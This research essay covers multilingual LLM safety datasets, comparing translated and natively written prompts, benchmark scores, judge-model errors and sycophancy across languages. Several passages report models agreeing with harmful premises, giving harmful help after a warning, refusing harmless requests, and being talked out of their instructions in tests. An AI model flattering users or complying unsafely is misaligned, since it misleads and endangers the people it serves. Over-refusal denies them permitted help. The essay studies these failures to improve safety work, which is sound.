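Later work supports the transfer from local to global, though it isn't a replication, because it tested judge models that label prompts rather than chatbots that refuse them. For *SEA-Guard*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026) trained judges only on material about Southeast Asian culture. The largest averaged 96.3 out of 100 on general safety prompts, compared with 94.7 for Qwen3Guard, but scored slightly lower on general replies, at 92.5 compared with 93.1. In preliminary tests, adding general safety data made the judges worse on cultural material, which resembles Aya's odd result with mixed data.

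Later datasets grade how severe a harm is, or record that people disagree about it, instead of simply classifying it as global or local.

### LinguaSafe and data of mixed origin

Ning, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LinguaSafe*, combine three kinds of data in one benchmark of 45,000 entries: translated, localised and native. It covers 12 languages:

- high-resource: English, Russian, Chinese, Vietnamese and Czech
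- medium-resource: Arabic, Korean, Thai, Hungarian and Serbian
- low-resource: Malay and Bengali

Lemofouet and colleagues describe part of LinguaSafe as natively written prompts, but Ning and colleagues gathered most of that text from forums, social media and existing web collections, with help from native speakers, rather than commissioning it. Forum posts show how people insult each other, but they aren't requests to a chatbot. The team also filtered the posts with Llama Guard 3 and a second judge model, which may have removed examples of some local harms, as in RefusEU.

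For the localised part, a language model translated English prompts, then graded and revised the translations before people reviewed them. In a check of 500 samples, plain translation by a language model had errors in 71% of the Bengali prompts and 36% of the Malay ones. The full process reduced these rates to 12% and 3%. Careful localisation is therefore a serious alternative to native writing when the subject applies across cultures.

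LinguaSafe's results vary a lot between languages. Its vulnerability score combines how poorly a model recognises harmful prompts in multiple-choice questions with how often it replies unsafely, so a lower score is better.

| Model | English | Russian | Thai | Hungarian | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.6 | 16.5 | 18.6 | 30.5 | 24.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.0 | 8.2 | 5.9 | 28.3 | 24.0 |
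| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.7 | 39.5 | 38.7 | 34.3 | 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 27.6 | 31.8 | 20.6 | 26.7 | 23.4 |

The paper says most models do much better in English, but English was the safest language for only four of the nine models it tested. Claude's low score in Thai also came with a high rate of over-refusal.

GPT-4o and Claude both did worse in Hungarian than in Bengali, although Hungarian has more web text. The Hungarian prompts might include more native posts or more severe harms, or the models might be weaker in Hungarian. LinguaSafe doesn't report entry counts or scores by origin, so it can't show whether native data is harder than translated data.

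### Native prompts in Southeast Asia

*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) is the benchmark that comes closest to answering this. It covers English, Burmese, Indonesian, Malay, Tagalog, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. The public set has 13,830 prompts and 7,810 replies, in three parts.

The 4,800 prompts in the general part are English safety prompts that Google's system translated and native speakers then edited. For the second part, which has 6,020 prompts, speakers chose cultural topics from their own countries and wrote a safe and an unsafe prompt about each, in both English and their own language.

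The last part has 3,010 prompts about local taboos. The team listed things people shouldn't do in each country and inserted them into English templates that ask for instructions or misleading content. Professionals then translated the prompts into the other languages.

Tasawong and colleagues tested how well judge models separate harmful prompts from the rest. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100 for a perfect judge. Each cell shows the English score first, then the average for the other seven languages.

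| Judge | Translated general prompts | Prompts by native writers | Templates about taboos |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.9 / 92.3 | 98.9 / 98.1 | 65.2 / 59.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 93.9 / 90.4 | 97.3 / 95.7 | 56.7 / 47.4 |
| PolyGuard Ministral 8B | 93.0 / 88.3 | 98.2 / 95.4 | 53.3 / 42.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.1 / 90.6 | 96.3 / 95.3 | 55.0 / 45.9 |

The native prompts were the easiest to judge. Their writers had to produce one clearly safe and one clearly unsafe prompt, and a judge can often spot an obviously bad intention without knowing the festival or politician involved. The taboo prompts were the hardest, although they came from English templates, because a judge has to know that the act is taboo.

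The drop from English to the other languages was also similar in every part, averaging 5.7 points for the translated prompts, 6.1 for the native ones and 5.4 for the taboos. Native writing widened the range of subjects but didn't reveal a bigger language gap here.

Part of the drop on taboos comes from how the score is calculated. A judge that guesses at random gets a score equal to the share of harmful prompts, which is about 50 in a balanced set. The taboo part contains more prompts that annotators labelled "sensitive", which the test treats as safe. Because this leaves fewer harmful prompts, an equally skilled judge would score lower.

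### When a low score doesn't show bad training data

When a model trained on translations does badly on native or cultural prompts, researchers often blame the translations. For example, Tasawong and colleagues report in *SEA-Guard* that their largest judge scored 61.7 on the taboo prompts in Southeast Asian languages, while PolyGuard Ministral, trained mostly on translations, scored 41.1. They take this as evidence that training data needs cultural grounding.

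Having native speakers write the data may well help, but these two judges also differ in size, base model and amount of training data. ShieldGemma 27B, a judge designed mainly for English, scored 59.4 on the same part. Gemma 3 27B, a general chat model that the team asked to classify the prompts, scored 65.3 in the benchmark paper. It beat ShieldGemma without any of the cultural training data, so much of the difference could come from what a large model has already learned about the region.

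A gap in scores between two test sets is hard to interpret because the native prompts may cover different subjects or describe worse harms. LinguaSafe's instructions allowed localisers to make a prompt more severe but not less. The judge may also make more mistakes on local replies, as GPT-4 may have done for Aya. Native prompts may also use slang or mixed languages that the model handles poorly whether or not the request is harmful.

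A second training run helps separate these explanations. Suppose a model trained on translations gives unsafe replies to 12% of translated test prompts and 25% of native ones. If a copy trained on native data gets 13% and 24%, the native test is probably just harder. If the copy gets 13% and 14%, the training data made the difference, though it still isn't clear which feature of the data was responsible.

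### A fair comparison

Native and translated data usually differ in both subject and wording, so a fair test needs to vary each separately. That takes four training sets in the same language:

| | Translated wording | Native wording |
|---|---|---|
| **Subjects from English data** | Existing English prompts, translated and proofread | A speaker gets a short description of each English prompt and writes a new one |
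| **Local subjects** | Speakers write about local subjects in English, and others translate the prompts | Speakers write about the same subjects in their own language |

If examples about local subjects help whether they are translated or written natively, a dataset builder can have native speakers suggest ideas in English and then translate them, but if native wording helps regardless of subject, native speakers need to write the data themselves.

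Everything else should stay the same across the four sets:

- **Harm category.** Each set has the same number of prompts about hate, elections, medical advice and so on.
- **Severity.** Speakers who don't know where a prompt came from rate it on LinguaSafe's four levels, from harmless but suspicious-looking to severe. The builder then keeps equal numbers at each level.
- **Number of examples.** All four sets have the same number of harmful and harmless prompts, and training takes the same number of steps.
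- **Reply quality.** The same people write or edit the replies for all four sets, under one guideline. Other speakers rate a sample, and the builder corrects any set with worse replies before training.

Researchers then train several copies of the same model on each set. The test prompts should cover all four combinations, include harmless requests, and come from writers who didn't work on the training data. Speakers should label the replies without knowing which copy wrote each one. Detecting a drop in the ASR from 10% to 7% by the usual statistical standards requires about 1,350 harmful test prompts per copy, or somewhat fewer if every copy answers the same prompts.

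Researchers who have native speakers write data in several languages should report results for each language separately, because an average can hide poor results in one of them. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* reports that Vicuna, an older model, had an average harmlessness score of 69.3 across the languages tested, but only 18.4 in Bengali.

### A protocol for native writing

The builder should list the main regions, dialects, religions and minorities among the language's speakers, then hire from each, though this can be difficult. Tasawong and colleagues found no qualified annotators for Laos, Cambodia, Brunei or East Timor. They also required writers to pass an English test, and the people who checked the SEA-Guard data were graduates. Someone who speaks only Burmese may know about scams and rumours that a graduate in Yangon has never heard of, and can write well if somebody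 else handles the English.

Writers should work without translation software or text copied from elsewhere, as Aya's writers did. They should type as they normally would, and the dataset should keep their spelling. Aya's Hindi writers used Latin letters, but their prompts were converted to Hindi script for the experiments, so the model didn't train on the text as they had typed it. For each harmful prompt, the writer should also write a harmless one on the same subject.

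Each record needs a few notes:

- dialect, region and script
- who could be harmed, and how
- whether the harm is local because of a word, a group or a law
- whether the model should answer, redirect or refuse

The last note prevents the problem with the Persian mother, since it separates "this could offend" from "refuse this".

A second speaker, from a different region if possible, labels the prompt without seeing the writer's label. LinguaSafe uses independent second annotation too, and sends a random 5% of its localised entries to safety and cultural experts, along with any entry whose reviewer wasn't confident. Teams collecting natively written data can do the same.

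Tasawong and colleagues had four people label each of the taboo prompts and replies, then used the majority label, or "sensitive" if there was no clear majority. Annotators disagreed more about cultural content than about general safety. For example, some Thai annotators considered criticism of the royal family safe and others didn't. A builder should keep the individual votes and check whether they differ by region or group. For sensitive prompts, IndoSafety's approach to historical controversies is a better model than refusal.

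Both Southeast Asian projects warned annotators about the material and let them stop if they felt uncomfortable. LinguaSafe made psychological support mandatory for reviewers who handled potentially traumatic content and checked in with them regularly. Builders should also mix in harmless prompts, limit how long anyone works on severe material in a day, let writers refuse a category without losing pay, and never require anyone to write abuse about their own group.

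Writers may need legal protection as well. Insulting the royal family is a crime in Thailand, so someone who writes an unsafe prompt about the family for a safety dataset could risk prosecution. The builder should get local legal advice first, store writers' names separately from their prompts, and never publish the two together.

### Splitting a fixed budget

Suppose a builder has $12,000 for prompts in one language and pays $18 an hour. The times in this example are invented. A translated prompt takes six minutes and costs $1.80, with three minutes for proofreading and three for another speaker to label it without seeing the English. A prompt written by a native speaker takes 20 minutes, including writing, notes, second review and paid breaks, and costs $6. Native writing also costs $1,500 upfront for recruitment, training and counselling.

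| Plan | Translated prompts | Native prompts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All translated | 6,667 | 0 | 6,667 |
| Split | 2,500 ($4,500) | 1,000 ($6,000, plus $1,500 at the start) | 3,500 |
| All native | 0 | 1,750 ($10,500, plus $1,500 at the start) | 1,750 |

The split is the best choice for most builders. The 2,500 translated prompts can cover the harms that translate well, and the 1,000 native prompts can cover five categories that don't, with 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts in each. Each category then has enough for 20 harmful prompts about each of five local groups or subjects, which is within the range that IndoSafety's writers started with.

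The split gives the builder 4,167 fewer translated prompts than the first plan. That loss is small if those prompts would mostly have repeated the same English ideas. If the model still fails on ordinary requests in the language, the loss is bigger, and more of the money should go to translation. The first plan also needs nearly twice as many replies as the split, and this budget doesn't cover replies.

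The time it takes to write a native prompt is the figure most likely to be wrong. If writing takes 30 minutes instead of 12, each prompt costs $11.40, and the same $6,000 buys only 526. The builder should time the first 50 prompts before settling on a split.

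## Writing and checking replies in the user's language

Each record needs a reply as well as a prompt, so a budget for prompts covers only half of it. A judge model's "safe" label doesn't show that the reply is good. The judge can pass a refusal that is in the wrong language, gives no reason or sends a user in Nairobi to an American helpline. It can also pass a refusal of a harmless request, since refusing does no obvious harm.

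Models often reply in the wrong language, as the 8-billion-parameter model trained on RefusEU did. In the joint test led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, one model answered Telugu prompts in English more than 75% of the time. Both models in that test rarely replied fully in Cantonese to Cantonese prompts. One of them answered half of these prompts in English and 42% in Mandarin.

The right reply can also depend on where the user lives. The Cantonese reviewer, who was judging for Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, pointed out that T. S. Eliot's copyright expired in Canada in 2016. Refusing to reproduce *The Waste Land* on copyright grounds would be over-refusal there, though it may be correct in a country with a longer copyright term.

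Some replies judged safe contain dangerous advice. When asked in English about a neighbour who makes unlicensed firearms, a model advised the user to avoid contact and tell the authorities. When asked in Farsi, it advised talking to the neighbour directly, and the judge accepted that reply.

### What a good reply record contains

Suppose someone in Nairobi asks in Swahili for a letter that will scare a noisy neighbour into moving out. The table shows an invented record before and after a Swahili speaker corrects it.

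| Field | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reply | "I can't help with that. Threats are illegal under state law. If you feel unsafe, call 911." | "I won't write a letter meant to frighten her, because it could make her feel unsafe at home. I can write a firm one asking for quiet after ten, which you could copy to the residents' committee. Shall I?" |
| Language | English | Swahili (translated here) |
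| Intended action | Refuse | Decline the threat and help with the noise |
| Reason given | American law | Harm to the neighbour |
| Local facts | Not checked | A speaker confirmed that such committees handle noise complaints, with the date |
| Harmless partner | None | A request for a polite letter about noise, answered in full |

A judge would probably label both replies safe, but the corrected one refuses only the threat. The harmless example paired with it teaches the model that letters to neighbours are fine. If nobody can confirm a local law or helpline, the writer should leave it out, because giving a wrong phone number is worse than giving none.

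Speakers should also decide how direct a refusal sounds. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, the report on the joint test, notes that speakers of French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tend to avoid blunt refusals as impolite. In Farsi, the explanation often came first and the refusal later, if at all. A builder who translates "I can't help with that" into every language would also be teaching the model English norms of politeness.

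Replies can be too polite, though. When a prompt raised the idea of denying girls an education, the English reply strongly condemned it, while the Farsi reply only mildly disagreed, saying that girls could benefit from school. Both replies were acceptable under the test's guidelines.

### The joint test in ten languages

The report came out in January 2026, but the testing ran up to February 2025, so its scores are for older models. Government bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

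The full set had 699 prompts per language. Of these, 448 covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime, and 251 tested whether a model could be talked out of its instructions. Some languages got only part of the set; the Cantonese team, for example, translated 148 prompts.

Human reviewers judged whether each reply was acceptable, meaning relevant and safe. The models are anonymized in the report. Model A averaged 85.1% and stayed above 80% in every language, while Model B averaged 73.7% and stayed above 60%. In the other languages, both models scored within about 10 to 15% of their English results, and in French the average gap was only about one percentage point. On privacy, however, English scored below the best other language, by about 8 points for Model A and about 14 for Model B.

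In all the languages, refusals usually included a reason or a legal alternative, but reviewers found the supporting information worse in Farsi than in English. Some refusals were also based on a misreading of the question. One model treated a pupil's name in a Telugu question as part of a school's name, then declined on privacy grounds. That reply would pass a safety check, but it is a poor training example.

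The test also compared the reviewers with a judge model from a third family. The reviewers and the judge disagreed on more than 5% of labels in six languages.

| Language | Disagreement | Something the reviewers noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% | 62% of outputs in one test were in English |
| Telugu | 15.0% | Some replies were hard to read, and many had nothing to do with the prompt |
| Mandarin | 10.6% | Replies sometimes justified risky details as "academic" |
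| Farsi | 8.9% | The judge missed refusals that didn't come at the start |
| French | 8.3% | The judge sometimes accepted a warning as enough |
| Korean | 6.7% | Reviewers sometimes changed their own labels on a second reading |

The most common cause was a reply that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful help anyway. The judge often accepted these replies.

The figures don't show that the judge works better in Kiswahili than in Japanese, even though Kiswahili is not among the six. The Japanese team reports that reviewers could see the judge's verdict while they labelled, and a reviewer who is unsure may go along with it. The Telugu and Farsi replies each had only one labeller. The true disagreement could be higher in any of the ten languages. In a companion exercise on models that carry out tasks with tools, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026),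 the disagreement ranged from 15% to 41%, and the judges again tended to be more lenient than people.

### When a model agrees with a dangerous premise

The mild Farsi reply about girls' schooling points to a failure that refusal rates don't measure. A user can ask the model to agree with a harmful or false belief without asking for any help. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong.

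Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, tested this in 38 languages with six open models. In one of their examples, a user plans to evade taxes and asks the model to agree that taxation is theft. The team wrote two replies to each prompt, one that agrees and one that disagrees or declines, and measured which the model found more probable. The score for a reply *y* of *N* tokens to a prompt *x* is

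*S*(*x*, *y*) = (1/*N*) Σ log P( *tᵢ* | *x*, *t*₁ … *tᵢ*₋₁ )

The score is the average log-probability per token, so longer replies aren't penalized for their length. If the agreeing reply scores −1.2 and the other −1.5, the team counts the model as sycophantic on that prompt. The model doesn't have to write anything, so the team can test it in languages it writes badly.

The study used 150 prompts on each of 33 topics, from diets to illegal activities. Its low-resource tier is broader than MultiJail's and includes Hindi, Bengali and Persian. Its "zero-shot" tier contains Assamese, Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Odia, which are almost absent from instruction training.

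| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

Safety-critical topics got no extra protection. Mistral's rate rose by 28.8 points on these topics between the high-resource and zero-shot tiers, and by 29.0 points on neutral ones. Sarvam-M, which has strong support for Indian languages, did as well in the low-resource tier as in the high-resource one, so the decline isn't inevitable.

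A count of refusals would miss most of this. In the tax example, the agreeing reply gives no instructions, so a judge looking for dangerous help may pass it. The better reply says that hiding income is fraud, but it doesn't refuse a task either, so both replies could be labeled "not a refusal".

Shah and colleagues' claim that their method separates a model's preferences from its fluency is too strong. A model that couldn't process the language and chose at random would score about 50%, and four of the six zero-shot rates lie between 45% and 57%. A rise from 26% to 45% could mean that Qwen agrees more, or that it can no longer distinguish the replies. Agreeing replies also tend to repeat the user's words, which could make them more probable in a language the model handles poorly. On dangerous topics, several models reached rates above 70% in languages such as Khmer and Lao. These rates are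 harder to explain by guessing, but repetition could still explain some of them. Prompts where the user is right and the model should agree would be a useful control.

Pokharel and Agrawal (2026), in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, measure a model's accuracy separately from its tendency to give in when challenged. They asked three models multiple-choice questions in six well-resourced languages, then challenged each answer without suggesting a different one. On a test of common misconceptions, Qwen 2.5 7B abandoned 64.3% of its correct answers in English but only 10.4% in Japanese, although it answered more questions correctly in English. Sycophancy can therefore be worst in the language in which a model is most accurate. Llama 3.1 8B more often changed answers that were already wrong. Pokharel and Agrawal count that as a failure too, but changing a wrong answer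 when challenged can be sensible.

For a dataset builder, this means adding records in which users state beliefs, some harmful and some true, with separate labels for whether the reply endorses the belief and whether it refuses. Comparing replies across languages can help find bad ones. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) counts cases where a model agrees in exactly one of six languages. Those replies are good ones for a speaker of that language to check first, though the count misses cases where the model agrees in two languages.

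### How a weak judge distorts a dataset

Suppose a model writes 1,000 replies in English and 1,000 in language X, and 100 in each set are unsafe. A judge flags 90% of the unsafe replies in English and 60% in language X. It also wrongly flags 5% of the safe replies in English and 10% in language X. The builder deletes every reply the judge flags.

| | English | Language X |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies caught | 90 | 60 |
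| Unsafe replies left in the training set | 10 | 40 |
| Safe replies deleted | 45 | 90 |
| Replies kept | 865 | 850 |
| Unsafe share of the kept replies | 1.2% | 4.7% |

The two training sets are nearly the same size, but the one in language X has four times as many unsafe replies. Overall accuracy overstates how well the judge works, because it labels 87% of the replies in language X correctly, while a judge that labeled every reply safe would score 90%.

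The errors won't be spread evenly. If the judge accepts warnings followed by harmful help, most of the 40 remaining replies will be of that kind, and fine-tuning will teach the model to write more of them. If the filter also requires a recognised refusal, it may delete polite refusals that, like the Farsi ones, come late in the reply.

Using the same judge to test the finished model hides the damage, because it overlooks the same failures again. A builder who knows both error rates can at least correct the average. If *q* is the share of replies the judge flags, *c* the share of unsafe replies it catches and *f* the share of safe replies it wrongly flags, the true unsafe share is

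*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*c* − *f*)

In language X, the judge flags 150 of 1,000 replies, so *p* = (0.15 − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10), or 10%. For English, the formula gives (0.135 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), also 10%. The correction recovers the total number of unsafe replies but can't identify them, so it helps with testing but not with cleaning the data.

Real judges can do worse than the invented one. In one Japanese part of the joint test, reviewers found 81 of Model 1's 400 replies unacceptable, but the judge had accepted 40 of those 81. It had also accepted 19 of the 30 Model 2 replies that reviewers found unacceptable. The judge missed about half of Model 1's bad replies and nearly two-thirds of Model 2's, yet it disagreed with reviewers on only 10% of all Model 1 replies and about 5% of Model 2's, because it never rejected a reply that they accepted. In an audit of 185 replies, *Component Translation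 and Judge-Labelled Refusal* also found that the judge and humans agreed less on unsafe compliance than on refusal.

A judge can also be less accurate in one language than in another, as in the invented case. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) compared two judges with human labels on replies to 50 harmful prompts per language. Qwen Guard matched 100% of the human labels in Korean but only 70% in Swahili, and Gemma Guard matched 88% in Korean and 64% in Swahili. The annotators read GPT-5's Korean translations of the replies, though, so some of the Swahili errors may come from the translation.

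False alarms can be just as serious. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* reports that, in ten languages, a small version of Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged 40 to 50% of harmless sentences that resembled hate speech. It also flagged about 65% of counter-speech, which argues against hate. The study used the model to detect hate speech, which isn't its intended task, so the rates may be lower for chatbot replies. But a good reply to a hateful request often argues against the hate, so a filter like this could delete many of the best examples.

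Researchers often skip validating judge models where they most need to. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) surveyed 33 papers that use judge models. Fifteen relied on a single model family. Eight did not compare the judge with any human or reference labels, and three of those eight used it on low-resource languages. Others validated the judge only in English.

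### A checking procedure

1. Run language identification on every reply and compare the result with the language of the request. Send mismatches to a speaker instead of deleting them, since the software makes mistakes. Speakers should also check a few apparent matches, since the joint test found Malay replies drifting into Indonesian.

2. Use two judges from different model families, neither of which wrote the replies, and hold back anything that either one flags. If two judges each catch 60% of unsafe replies and their errors are independent, only 16 of 100 get through instead of 40. If they make the same mistakes, all 40 still do. Different families don't guarantee independent errors. RefusEU paired Llama Guard with PolyGuard, whose training labels came partly from Llama Guard.

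3. Have speakers label a sample for each language and harm category without seeing the judges' verdicts. Much of the sample should come from replies that both judges passed, because that's where the missed failures are. In the example with one judge, a random 50 of the 850 kept replies in language X would have roughly a 9% chance of containing no unsafe reply. A sample of 150 would almost always contain some.

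4. Calculate error rates separately for harmful and harmless items in each language. For replies, these are the share of unsafe ones that the judges miss and the share of safe ones that they flag. For requests, they are the model's ASR and its over-refusal rate. Two speakers should label the harmless requests, because the experts who checked Neuwinger's prompts disputed about a third of those labels.

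5. Keep a test set that speakers wrote and that nobody uses for training or for adjusting the judges. It should include harmful requests, harmless ones and stated beliefs. Speakers should label the model's replies to it after each training run.

The fourth step takes more data than builders may expect. Measuring a catch rate of about 60% to within 10 points requires around 90 unsafe replies. If one reply in ten is unsafe, speakers would have to read about 900 replies to find that many. Using the rejected replies in preference data would take less reading, but those are often blatantly unsafe, so the builder should add some that warn the user and then help anyway.

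Published checks show why the counts matter. For *IndicSafe* (2026), a South Asian benchmark, 18 bilingual annotators labelled 3,000 replies, and their agreement with GPT-4o averaged 0.64 on Cohen's κ, where 1 is perfect. A κ value alone can't show how many unsafe replies GPT-4o would leave in a dataset. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* reports a 24% unsafe rate for one group of Yoruba prompts, but this represents only six replies, which were labelled unsafe by machine and not checked by a Yoruba speaker.

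A second judge can also change a result. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) reports over 92% agreement between its main judge and human labels on 1,280 samples balanced across languages and risk types. It then rescored its method with Llama Guard. On one test of a Llama model, the attack success rate was 2.26%, against 6.03% for a rival method. On another, the rates were 4.61% and 4.65%, which is no real difference, although the paper treats both results as confirmation.

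If the judges still miss many unsafe replies in a language, its speakers can read every reply the judges pass. At two minutes per reply and $18 an hour, reading the 850 replies in language X would cost $510. Reading every reply would be too slow for a million synthetic records, but it's affordable for a small set that native speakers have already spent weeks writing.
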